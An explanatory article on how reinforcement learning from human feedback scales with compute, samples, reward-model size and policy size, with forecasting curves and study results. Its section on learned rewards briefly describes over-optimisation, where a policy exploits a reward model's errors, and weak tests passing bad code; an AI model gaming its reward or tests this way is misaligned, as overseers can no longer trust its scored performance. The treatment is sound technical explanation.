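# How reinforcement learning from human feedback scales with model size and compute

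## How policy-gradient RLHF works and what its compute budget consists of

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on ratings of its own answers. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring system rates each answer, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that answers with high ratings become more likely. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on summarising text. OpenAI then used it to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe. The same loop works with automatic ratings, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct, and most scaling measurements since 2025 use these.

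Scaling RLHF means using more compute for a larger model, more prompts, more answers to each prompt, or more rounds of training. For pretraining, researchers have fitted formulas that predict fairly well how much extra compute improves the model. Similar formulas for reinforcement learning have taken longer to develop. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the way reinforcement learning couples data collection with learning. The model writes its own training data, so changing the compute budget also changes the data it learns from.

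### The stages of training

The model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text, where it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it then learns to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, hired labelers wrote these answers, and the data covered about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the SFT baseline, against which researchers measure the gains from reinforcement learning.

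The next step is to train the reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number instead of text. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model learned to reproduce their rankings. The training objective treats the difference between two answers' scores as the log odds that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring one, so a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of that preference and a gap of 2 to 88%.

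Reinforcement learning then starts from the SFT baseline, now called the policy. In each training step, the policy writes one or more complete answers, or rollouts, to every prompt in a batch (sampling). A reward model or an automatic check scores each rollout (scoring). The optimiser changes the policy's weights based on the scores (updating), and the system copies the new weights to the machines that do the sampling. The updated policy must then write new answers. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, attribute the method's distinctive compute demands to this requirement, because pretraining and SFT use a fixed body of text, while reinforcement learning must keep generating its own.

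### The policy update

Policy-gradient methods move the weights in the direction that raises the expected score. Leaving out some refinements, that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big] - \beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here x is a prompt, y a rollout, y_t its t-th token, and π_θ the policy with weights θ. The gradient of the log-probability points towards weights that make the token more likely. The advantage A_t is how much better the rollout scored than a baseline. The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts that beat the baseline and lowers it for tokens in rollouts that fell short.

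The last term penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model π_ref, usually the SFT baseline. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away from π_ref. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

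InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Both algorithms limit how much one batch can change the probability of any token, and they differ mainly in the baseline they compare rewards against. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict the score at each token. The critic is typically about as large as the policy and needs similar memory and compute. Its predictions are difficult to learn because the reward usually arrives only at the last token. GRPO has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average score from each and divides by their standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage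 of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

The drawback of GRPO's saving is that the policy learns nothing from a prompt when all 16 answers get the same score, because every advantage is then zero. Sampling the answers still uses the same compute. Gholipour and colleagues call such a group degenerate. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, all 16 samples will fail 44% of the time.

Developers treat the KL term as optional when an automatic check supplies the reward. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) omits it from its starting algorithm, following several reports on large training runs. Cheng and colleagues used the KL term and a bonus for varied output on easy problems, but removed both on hard problems, where the two terms made training unstable.

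### Learned and verifiable rewards

A learned reward comes from a reward model, while a verifiable reward comes from a program that compares the final number with the known answer or runs the code against tests. Verifiable rewards are usually 1 or 0. Some set-ups combine features of both. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model both on preference pairs for general chat and on correctness labels for tasks with a definite answer. Scores from such a model still count as learned rewards, because the policy is trained on the model's estimates rather than on the results of a check.

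A learned reward includes the reward model's errors, which can be large. In the InstructGPT project, labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the preferences of labelers outside their training group 69.6% of the time. A policy trained long enough against a reward model starts to find answers that the model overrates, which is called over-optimisation. Verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as code tests, leave less room for this, though weak tests can also pass bad code. If extra training stops helping in a study that uses a learned reward, the reward model may be the cause, and the result may not apply to verifiable rewards.

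A reward of 1 or 0 gives no guidance on a prompt that the policy always fails, whereas a reward model still ranks the wrong answers against each other. Gholipour and colleagues note that such sparse rewards may require several samples before the scores separate good behaviour from bad. A sample count that suits hard mathematics may therefore be wasteful for chat. PPO with a learned reward also runs four models (policy, reference, reward model and critic), while GRPO with an automatic check and no KL term runs one.

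### The sampling budget

Cheng and colleagues define the sampling budget as the total number of rollouts in a run:

C = B_p × n × M

A run draws B_p × n × M rollouts, where B_p is the number of prompts per batch, n the number of samples per prompt and M the number of training steps. With 64 prompts per batch, 16 samples per prompt and 1,000 steps, that is 64 × 16 × 1,000 = 1,024,000 rollouts. The total is the same with 16 prompts per batch and 64 samples per prompt, or with 250 steps and a batch four times as large. The split still matters in practice, because more machines can process a larger batch in parallel, but each training step has to wait for the previous one.

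The number of tokens a run generates is the number of rollouts multiplied by the average answer length. At 500 tokens per answer, roughly a page of text, the example run's 1,024,000 rollouts generate 512 million tokens. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on a Cantonese-language reasoning model, gives an average of about 3,700 tokens per rollout for its larger model. At that length, the example run would generate about 3.8 billion tokens.

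### Where the compute goes

Sampling usually takes most of the time because the policy writes one token at a time, and each token has to wait for the previous one. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) states formally that the chain of dependent steps in sampling grows in proportion to the length of the answer, while scoring has no such chain. *Jet-RL* (2026) reports that the reference model, reward model and critic each read a finished answer in a single forward pass.

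Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, timed GRPO training of a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens and three kinds of reward:

| Task and source of the reward | Sampling | Scoring | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, rule-based check | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Code, execution in a sandbox | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| Open-ended tasks, 7B model as judge | 71% | 7% | 22% |

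Other measurements of the share of time spent on sampling vary more widely. For PPO with a learned reward, *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports more than 68.4%. *RL in the Wild* (2025), a study of training jobs with verifiable rewards, reports over 80% for coding but only about 30–40% for some video-understanding tasks. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on production-style prompts with fairly short answers and 58% on a variant with longer reasoning. Answer length explains much of this variation. In *CantoneseLLM v2*'s reinforcement learning, sampling took 37% of the time for the 8-billion-parameter model during the first 150 steps and 81% in the later, longer stage, as the model's reasoning grew.

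Scoring by rule takes almost no time, only 0.003 hours over those 150 steps. The whole stage with verifiable rewards still used 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for the project's continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation combined, and failed attempts added another 775. Anyone planning a run should probably allow for failures on a similar scale, although one project is weak evidence for a typical ratio.

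### Why the units of compute rank runs differently

Researchers report compute in rollouts, tokens, floating-point operations (FLOP) or GPU-hours, and the choice of unit can change which of two runs looks larger. Suppose one run trains a 70-billion-parameter policy on 1,024,000 rollouts of 500 tokens, and another trains an 8-billion-parameter policy on 512,000 rollouts of 3,700 tokens. The first run has twice as many rollouts, but the second has 3.7 times as many tokens. A forward pass takes roughly two FLOP per parameter per token, so the first run uses about 2.4 times as many FLOP for sampling.

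FLOP and GPU-hours also differ in how they divide compute between generation and updates. An update needs a forward and a backward pass, about three times the FLOP of generating the same tokens once, yet updating takes far less time in Gao and colleagues' measurements. Generation is limited by memory speed and leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle. Uneven answer lengths leave GPUs idle too. In the same experiments, three quarters of the answers ran to no more than about 1,100 tokens while the longest reached 16,000, and GPUs that had finished short answers sat idle until the long ones were done. The team grouped the prompts with long answers into separate steps and overlapped the stages of training, which cut training time by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6 against a common training framework, with almost identical accuracy curves. Two runs with the same C can thus differ twofold in GPU-hours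 because of engineering alone. GPU-hours also depend on the chip, and Khatri and colleagues count hours on Nvidia GB200s, Cheng and colleagues on H200s, and Gao and colleagues on H800s.

Cheng and colleagues measured compute in rollouts because nobody can reliably predict before a run how long the answers will become. When they repeated their analysis in tokens, the pattern was nearly the same, because average answer length stayed almost constant. That holds for one model on one kind of problem, so rollout counts alone are a poor way to compare compute between models or tasks.

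### Measures of success

Win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against its SFT baseline. The Elo rating system, borrowed from chess, puts many such pairwise results on one scale, where a lead of D points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A lead of 100 points means 64%, and 400 points means 91%. InstructGPT's 73.4% corresponds to about 176 points. Elo gains are easier to add up than win-rate gains, because going from 90% to 95% takes almost twice as many points as going from 50% to 60%.

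The reward-model score is the average number that the reward model assigns to the policy's answers. It takes little compute to track during training, but it can't serve as independent evidence of quality because training pushes it up directly. Scores from two reward models also don't share a scale. The reward model's training loss depends only on differences between scores, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, which they did by setting the average score of the labelers' demonstrations to 0.

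In best-of-n, the policy draws n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, without any training of the policy. Hou and colleagues use this method to test how well a reward model identifies good answers. Here n is the number of answers drawn during evaluation or use, which is separate from the n in the sampling budget.

For verifiable tasks, the usual measure is the pass rate, the share of rollouts judged correct. Khatri and colleagues compute it every 100 training steps from 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, and fit their forecasting curves to the results. Cheng and colleagues add best@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k, and worst@k, the share with all k correct. If a policy solves a problem 30% of the time, it has a 76% chance of at least one success in four tries and a less than 1% chance of four successes. Training can improve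 one measure without improving another. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of majority votes over K answers on two mathematics benchmarks, but did not raise the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the K.

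## Finding out which inputs are worth scaling

A developer with extra compute must choose between more samples, a larger reward model, more prompts and a larger policy. Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, ran the first broad test of these options in December 2024. They trained more than 20 models with one RLHF pipeline, changing one input at a time. Later studies have confirmed some of their results and contradicted others.

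The SFT baseline in most runs was GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, which the team trained mainly with PPO. General chat made up about 40% of the data, and mathematics and code about 30% each. Most scores came from five benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming), GSM8K (school word problems) and MMLU (exam questions on many subjects). The team also used AlignBench, which covers requests in Chinese, and removed its mathematics and reasoning questions to measure general preferences.

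### More samples or a larger reward model

The policy wrote 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers to each prompt. Scores improved most between 1 and 4 samples and more slowly after that. These are the results for PPO at 4 and 16 samples per prompt, with two sizes of reward model:

| Reward model, samples per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT baseline) | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
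| 9B, 4 samples | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 9B, 16 samples | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B, 4 samples | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 32B, 16 samples | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

With the 9B reward model, quadrupling the rollouts increased the average gain over the baseline by 0.7 points, from 1.6 to 2.3. With the 32B reward model, it added 0.1 points. Part of the reason is that MMLU fell by a point as the samples increased. Without MMLU, the extra rollouts added 0.9 points with the smaller reward model and 0.4 with the larger one. The team reports no error bars, and a difference of 0.1 is too small to distinguish from noise.

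GRPO's average scores were always within 0.3 points of PPO's. The two algorithms were more alike than usual in this pipeline because the team's PPO also normalised each prompt's rewards across that prompt's samples. GRPO was less stable, and the team steadied it by multiplying negative rewards by a constant below 1. It also drifted further from the SFT baseline and produced longer answers. Since GRPO needs no critic, the similar scores favour it when memory is limited.

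The GRPO runs also allow a rough comparison of gains per unit of compute. At 4 samples per prompt, replacing the 9B reward model with the 32B one raised the average score from 52.0 to 53.6. Keeping the 9B model and drawing 16 samples raised it to 53.1, but took four times the compute. The larger reward model adds only about 43% to the FLOP of a run, because it reads each answer once, while the policy must write the answer and then train on it. Training the larger reward model takes extra compute, but the comparison still favours it. Hou and colleagues recommend starting with a larger reward model and about 4 to 8 samples per prompt when adding compute.

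### Samples and batch size

The effect of taking more samples per prompt is hard to isolate in this experiment because the batch size grew too. The team updated the weights once every 128 × n rollouts, where n is the number of samples per prompt, so a batch held 128 rollouts at n = 1 and 2,048 at n = 16. This kept the number of training steps equal across runs, but the improvement could have come from comparing more answers to the same prompt or from averaging over a larger batch. The team mentions both explanations.

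Khatri and colleagues later separated the effects of samples per prompt and batch size, using automatic checks on mathematics problems. When they varied the samples per prompt from 8 to 32 and held the total batch fixed, the training curves barely changed. When they enlarged the batch, the policy learned more slowly at first but eventually reached a higher pass rate. Some of the benefit attributed to extra samples in the 2024 study therefore probably came from the larger batch size. The study may also understate that benefit because it kept the learning rate constant, and a larger batch gives a less noisy gradient that can support a higher learning rate.

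The gains do not always level off at 4 to 8 samples. A month later, in *T1*, a project with the same first author, Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers per prompt. A 14-billion-parameter policy gained over 6 points on GPQA with 64 samples and around 3 with 4. They first taught the policy to reason at length, with trial and error, and then sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Both steps make the answers more varied, so each extra sample is more likely to contain something new. The best number of samples also depends on the total budget, which a later section covers.

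### Why best-of-n improves more than training

Hou and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n selection. As n grew, the average score across MATH, GPQA, LiveCodeBench and GSM8K improved considerably more with best-of-n than with PPO using n samples per prompt. They took this as a sign that the reward model could pick out better answers than PPO had trained the policy to write.

A gap of this kind would appear even with a perfect reward model, because n has a different role in each method. Best-of-n makes n attempts at the test question. If the policy solves a question 10% of the time and the reward model always spots a correct answer, best-of-4 succeeds 34% of the time and best-of-16 succeeds 81%. A trained policy gets one attempt at a question it hasn't seen, and extra samples during training only make the gradient estimate more precise. Once that estimate is nearly exact, more samples can't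 improve the step, whereas best-of-n keeps improving as long as correct answers turn up and the reward model picks them. However, best-of-n needs n times the inference compute every time someone uses the model.

Errors in the reward model widen the gap. Best-of-n only picks among answers sampled from the original policy, so it can't make any answer more than n times as likely. PPO has no such limit. Over many steps, even with the KL penalty, it can move the policy towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the scores are least reliable.

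Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, show that a test on fixed answers can favour judges that train worse policies. They trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, then used the judges to train story-writing policies with online direct preference optimisation, an algorithm that learns from pairs of the policy's current answers. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with a 32B reference judge more often than judges that answered directly. According to the same reference judge, however, the direct judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings.

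Training raised their 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement with the reference from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy that learned from it reached an Elo score of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when a policy that learned from the untrained judge was at 542. The experiment shows that a reward model's score on fixed answers, which is also what best-of-n provides, is a weak guide to how it will perform once the policy starts to change. It doesn't show that reasoning is harmful, because the reference judge is itself a trained model and the reasoning and non-reasoning judges also differed in training method.

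### More prompts for the policy and the reward model

The team collected more than 200,000 prompts for training the policy and tracked its scores as it trained on them. The reward-model score rose throughout, while scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly at first and then barely moved. Because the policy saw new prompts only by training for more steps, these results may reflect longer training as much as the number of prompts.

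*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell as the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% and then 50%, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts. By contrast, in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained on more than 50,000 mathematics problems with automatically checked answers and found that error rates kept falling along a predictable curve. An imperfect reward model is therefore a likely reason for the early plateau in the 2024 study, though the tasks and models also differ.

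Adding training data for the reward model improved performance more steadily. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on answers to a set of 11,000 mathematics questions. In one series they used every question and varied the number of answers per question from 5 to 40. In the other they kept 40 answers per question and varied the number of questions, starting from one eighth of the set. The two series can be compared at equal size, since 11,000 questions with 5 answers each and 1,375 questions with 40 answers each both give 55,000 answers. At equal size, the reward model trained on more questions did better in best-of-4 and best-of-64 on 500 MATH problems, with a larger lead in best-of-64. Performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions.

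The team also tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They labelled each step automatically by having a model complete the solution from that step many times and counting how often it reached the correct answer. Process reward models were better at picking answers on MATH, where they had step labels, but gave mixed results on GPQA and LiveCodeBench, where they had none. The team didn't train a policy on these or on the reward models from the data experiment. Fixed tests can be poor predictors of training results, so these findings are promising but don't yet show that either kind of reward model produces a better policy.

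### Larger policies

The most discouraging result was that larger policies gained less. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA fell from 4.4 points for a 9B policy to 1.9 points for a 200B policy. The gain also shrank as the policy grew when the reward model was 200B.

Larger policies start from higher scores and have fewer errors left to fix. The 9B baseline averaged 32.3 on these three benchmarks, so a gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. A gain of 1.9 points would remove the same share if the 200B policy had started at about 71. Hou and colleagues don't give its starting scores, but 71 would have been unusually high for 2024. In the *T1* paper's comparison, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 76.6 on 500 MATH problems and 53.6 on GPQA. It would have needed about 83 on LiveCodeBench to average 71. The higher starting point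 explains some of the decline but probably not all of it. The reward model may explain more, since a 32B model judged answers from a policy six times its size, but it can't be the whole cause because the gains also shrank under the 200B reward model. The team also used the same training strategy at every size, and settings that suit a 9B policy may not suit a 200B one.

In later work on mathematics and reasoning, by contrast, larger policies mostly gained more from reinforcement learning. In *T1*, it raised average scores on four benchmarks by 11.6 points for a 14B policy and 14.1 points for a 32B policy from the same model family. Tan and colleagues measured the proportional fall in errors, to allow for different starting points, and found that larger policies learned more efficiently, with the advantage levelling off beyond 32B. The 2024 finding is therefore a poor predictor of gains on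 tasks with checkable answers. It remains more relevant to learned rewards, where policy size has been tested less.

### Preferences behaved differently from reasoning

On AlignBench, scores dropped significantly at 16 samples per prompt, and the 9B reward model clearly beat the 32B one. The team suggested that the larger reward model had overfitted noise in the human preference data, but didn't test this. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* offers some support, because it found that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than highly accurate ones. But its reward models were based on Longformer, an older and much smaller language model, and its experiments covered only the relevance, factuality and completeness of answers to questions.

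The best evidence against a general rule of preferring small reward models for chat comes from *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report from Nvidia in which Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B policy with reward models of 7B to 72B. The largest gave the best scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, after a correction for style. The 7B reward model's scores rose partly because answers got longer, which users may not want. The 72B reward model also gave about 3% higher accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, while code scores differed by less than 1%. The AlignBench result therefore looks more like a feature of one reward model and its data than support for the rule.

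### The comparison with pretraining

Hou and colleagues conclude that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining. They ran no pretraining experiments, so the comparison relies on published scaling laws, which describe how the loss on held-out text changes as model size and data grow over several orders of magnitude. In their RLHF experiments, they raised one input at a time, at most about 20-fold, and scored the results on benchmarks. Pretraining also gives diminishing returns when only one input grows, for example when a small model is trained on more and more text.

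In a pipeline with a learned reward of fixed quality, extra samples and longer training soon stop helping, and the team names inaccurate reward models as a possible cause. The results were quite different when Khatri and colleagues checked answers automatically instead. They trained an 8B policy for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its pass rate stayed close to a curve they had fitted to the first half of the run.

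## Forecasting a large run from smaller ones

If a training curve follows a known formula, a developer can fit the formula to the start of a run and predict roughly where the run will end. Khatri and colleagues tested whether this works for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. Their main comparisons used runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth as long as their largest run. A reliable forecast would let a team compare many recipes in smaller runs and do only one full-size run.

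### The curve and how to fit it

Each point on the curve is the policy's pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems. The team chose these at random from a dataset of about 53,000 and trained on the rest, so the forecast applies to problems like the ones in training.

The team discards the measurements from the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which cover about one pass through the training problems. Pass rates climb quickly and almost in a straight line during this period, and less stable recipes often stall early. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the remaining points follow an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve:

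$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here C is the compute used so far in GPU-hours, whereas in the sampling budget it meant a number of rollouts. The other symbols are:

- R_0, the pass rate of the SFT baseline
- A, the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit
- C_mid, the compute at which the policy has made half of the gain from R_0 to A
- B, the steepness of the curve, where a larger value means that the policy gets close to the ceiling sooner after C_mid

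Fitting A, B and C_mid all at once is difficult with so few points, so the team tries every ceiling from 0.45 to 0.80, in steps of 0.005, with each of 100 values of C_mid between 100 and 40,000 hours. They solve for B for each pair and keep the combination with the smallest squared error. An easier benchmark would need a wider search, because this one can't return a ceiling above 0.80.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a policy starts at a pass rate of 0.25 and has a ceiling of 0.61 and a C_mid of 3,000 GPU-hours. The table gives its pass rate for two values of B:

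| GPU-hours | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 6,000 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 12,000 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 24,000 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

With B = 1, the first 3,000 hours add 18 points and the last 12,000 add about 3. Reaching 90% of the policy's possible gain takes nine times C_mid, or 27,000 hours, with B = 1 and three times C_mid, or 9,000 hours, with B = 2. In the team's large mathematics runs, B was between about 1.7 and 2.4, so the right-hand column is closer to what they observed.

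Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, which the sigmoid approximates when C is far above C_mid. The team preferred the sigmoid because a power law fitted to the first half of their longest run predicted a ceiling of 1.0, but the pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

### How demanding the tests were

A fit to the points between 1,500 and 50,000 hours forecast a ceiling of 0.645 for the 100,000-hour run of the 8B policy. The run took 7,400 steps of 2,048 rollouts, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655.

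The close match is good evidence that the recipe stays stable over a long run, but weaker evidence that the forecast is accurate. With the fitted values of C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70, the policy had already made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 hours, and the curve predicted 98% by 100,000. The predicted rise in pass rate over the second half was therefore at most 0.03, whatever the starting pass rate. Ceilings varied by up to 0.015 in either direction across three repeats of a smaller run, and the team treats 0.02 as the margin of error. A forecast of no change over the second half would have missed by little more than that margin.

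The team's run with Llama-4 Scout was more demanding. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters, about 17 billion, for each token. The team fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended the run to 45,000, nearly three times as far. Over that stretch, the fitted curve rises from 90% to 98% of the possible gain. For the standard 8B run, which the team fitted to 8,000 hours and extended to 16,000, it rises from 90% to 97%. All three forecasts started when the policy had a tenth or less of its gain left to make, so they are weaker evidence about forecasts made near C_mid, when a developer could still save most of the budget.

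### What raises the ceiling and what saves compute

The team developed their final recipe, ScaleRL, by changing one component at a time in a baseline similar to GRPO. Most of these runs used about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because the baseline became unstable beyond that.

Some changes raised the fitted ceiling. The sampling and training machines calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the policy's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing the baseline's DAPO loss with CISPO also raised it by a wide margin. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen past a set limit, while CISPO caps the token's weight in the update but continues to learn from it. The ceiling also rose when the team left out prompts whose answers had all received the same score, and when it retired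 prompts that the policy already solved at least 90% of the time.

Other changes mainly saved compute. Commonly, the policy writes a large batch of answers and then trains on it for several updates, so the later updates use answers from an outdated policy. With PipelineRL, the sampling machines receive new weights after every update, even in the middle of an answer. This reduces idle time, and the policy reached a similar ceiling with less compute. The paper's abstract lists the choice of sampling scheme among the details that mainly affect efficiency, but an appendix describes it as one of the few choices that change the ceiling. The measured difference in ceiling was slight, so a planner can count only on faster training.

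The team then started from the complete recipe, undid one change at a time, and trained each variant for 16,000 hours. This time, the ceilings were all within about 0.02 of each other. Going back to the DAPO loss lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly affected the ceiling. The 32-bit arithmetic made little difference to the 8B policy but helped Scout.

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile if each component has a fixed effect. The team's explanation is that the components protect against the same instabilities, so removing one matters less when the others are in place. The short runs may also have exaggerated the differences in ceiling, since each run gives only about 17 measurements between 1,500 and 4,000 hours, which is few for fitting three parameters. The later result is more reliable because the runs were four times as long. It suggests that once a recipe is stable, most further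 refinements will save compute without raising the ceiling.

The choice between whole recipes matters more. Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL with their own versions of four published recipes, from DeepSeek, Qwen (DAPO), Magistral and MiniMax. ScaleRL reached the highest ceiling, 0.61. Some recipes that looked better at small budgets ended up behind, and the team conclude in their conference slides that longer training can't fix a recipe with a low ceiling. The comparison probably favours ScaleRL somewhat, because they tuned it on the same model and data, although they gave the DAPO and MiniMax recipes larger batches to compensate for discarded prompts.

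To compare two recipes, the team first compares their ceilings. If the ceilings differ by less than 0.02, the team refits both curves using the average ceiling and prefers the recipe with the larger B.

### Larger batches, longer answers and larger models

With the recipe fixed, the team varied the inputs that take more compute. The standard run used 768 rollouts per step, 16 samples per prompt and a limit of about 14,000 tokens per answer. Each other row changes one of these settings or the model:

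| Run | Ceiling (A) | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8B run | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| 512 rollouts per step | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| 8 samples per prompt | 0.585 | 2,542 | 2.44 |
| 24 samples per prompt | 0.590 | 3,054 | 2.22 |
| 32 samples per prompt | 0.595 | 2,936 | 2.07 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
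| Llama-4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Larger batches and longer answers each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points and made C_mid more than four times as large, so whether they help depends on the budget. If every run starts at a pass rate of 0.25, the fitted curves predict about 0.60 at 16,000 GPU-hours for the standard run and 0.51 for both the larger batch and the longer answers. The larger batch overtakes the standard one at about 42,000 GPU-hours, or at about 30,000 if the starting pass rate is 0.40 and 51,000 if it is 0.10. A team with 10,000 GPU-hours for a similar model should choose the smaller batch if it cares only about problems like those in training.

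The case for large batches is stronger on outside benchmarks, where the policy trained with 2,048 rollouts per step was well ahead of the one trained with 768 throughout the run. Longer answer limits and larger models also seemed to help the policy generalise.

With the batch fixed at 768 rollouts, the number of samples per prompt mattered much less. The fitted ceilings ranged from 0.585 to 0.610 with no clear trend, a spread close to the margin of error. The team notes that larger differences might appear with batches of 2,000 rollouts or more.

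Scout had a ceiling 10 points above that of the standard 8B run, and it passed the 8B policy with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. That is a strong argument for using a larger model when one is available. However, the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The one-sixth figure also excludes the compute used to pretrain Scout.

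The formula also worked for a run that mixed mathematics and code. Each subject followed its own curve, with a ceiling of 0.595 for mathematics and 0.615 for code. Code had a much lower B of 1.09, so its pass rate approached the ceiling more slowly, and getting most of the gain would take longer training.

### Unstable runs

The sigmoid can only rise, so it can't describe a policy that gets worse. The team's baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and their version of DeepSeek's recipe after about 6,000. A curve fitted to the first few thousand hours of either run would have forecast further progress.

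The usual warning sign was truncation, where an answer reaches the token limit before it is complete. As the policy's reasoning grows longer, more answers are truncated, leaving fewer useful rollouts in each batch. At 768 rollouts per step, truncation rates of 10–15% typically led to a decline, and the policy didn't recover without intervention. In the standard ScaleRL runs the rate stayed below 5% for over 90% of training, and for Scout it stayed below 2%. ScaleRL controls answer length by interrupting the policy at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens with an instruction to stop thinking and answer.

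Truncation doesn't explain every failure. GSPO, another loss function the team tried, reached a high ceiling in short experiments, but several runs suddenly diverged. The team could recover the 8B runs by restarting from an earlier checkpoint, but Scout diverged again after each restart, and they found no bug to explain it. Small experiments can miss an instability that appears only in a larger model. A developer who has tested a recipe at 8B needs at least a short trial at the intended size before trusting the forecast.

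### Fits made too early

The ceiling is hardest to estimate when a forecast would be most useful. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the sigmoid independently in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14B Qwen3 model with GRPO, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and code, and scored it on public benchmarks. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued both runs to step 350, which brought the total compute to nearly twice that of the first 200 steps.

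The sigmoid and a log-linear law, under which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, both fitted the first 200 steps with an average R² above 0.99. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over those steps and separated only in the extension. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The run with added code levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted, and the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its scores. A good fit to the first part of a run therefore doesn't show which forecast will be more accurate.

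The log-linear and sigmoid fits forecast very different gains on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. In the run on mathematics alone, the policy scored 33% at step 200. From there, the log-linear fit adds about 4 points for every doubling of compute, without limit, while the sigmoid fit has a ceiling of 36%, only 3 points higher.

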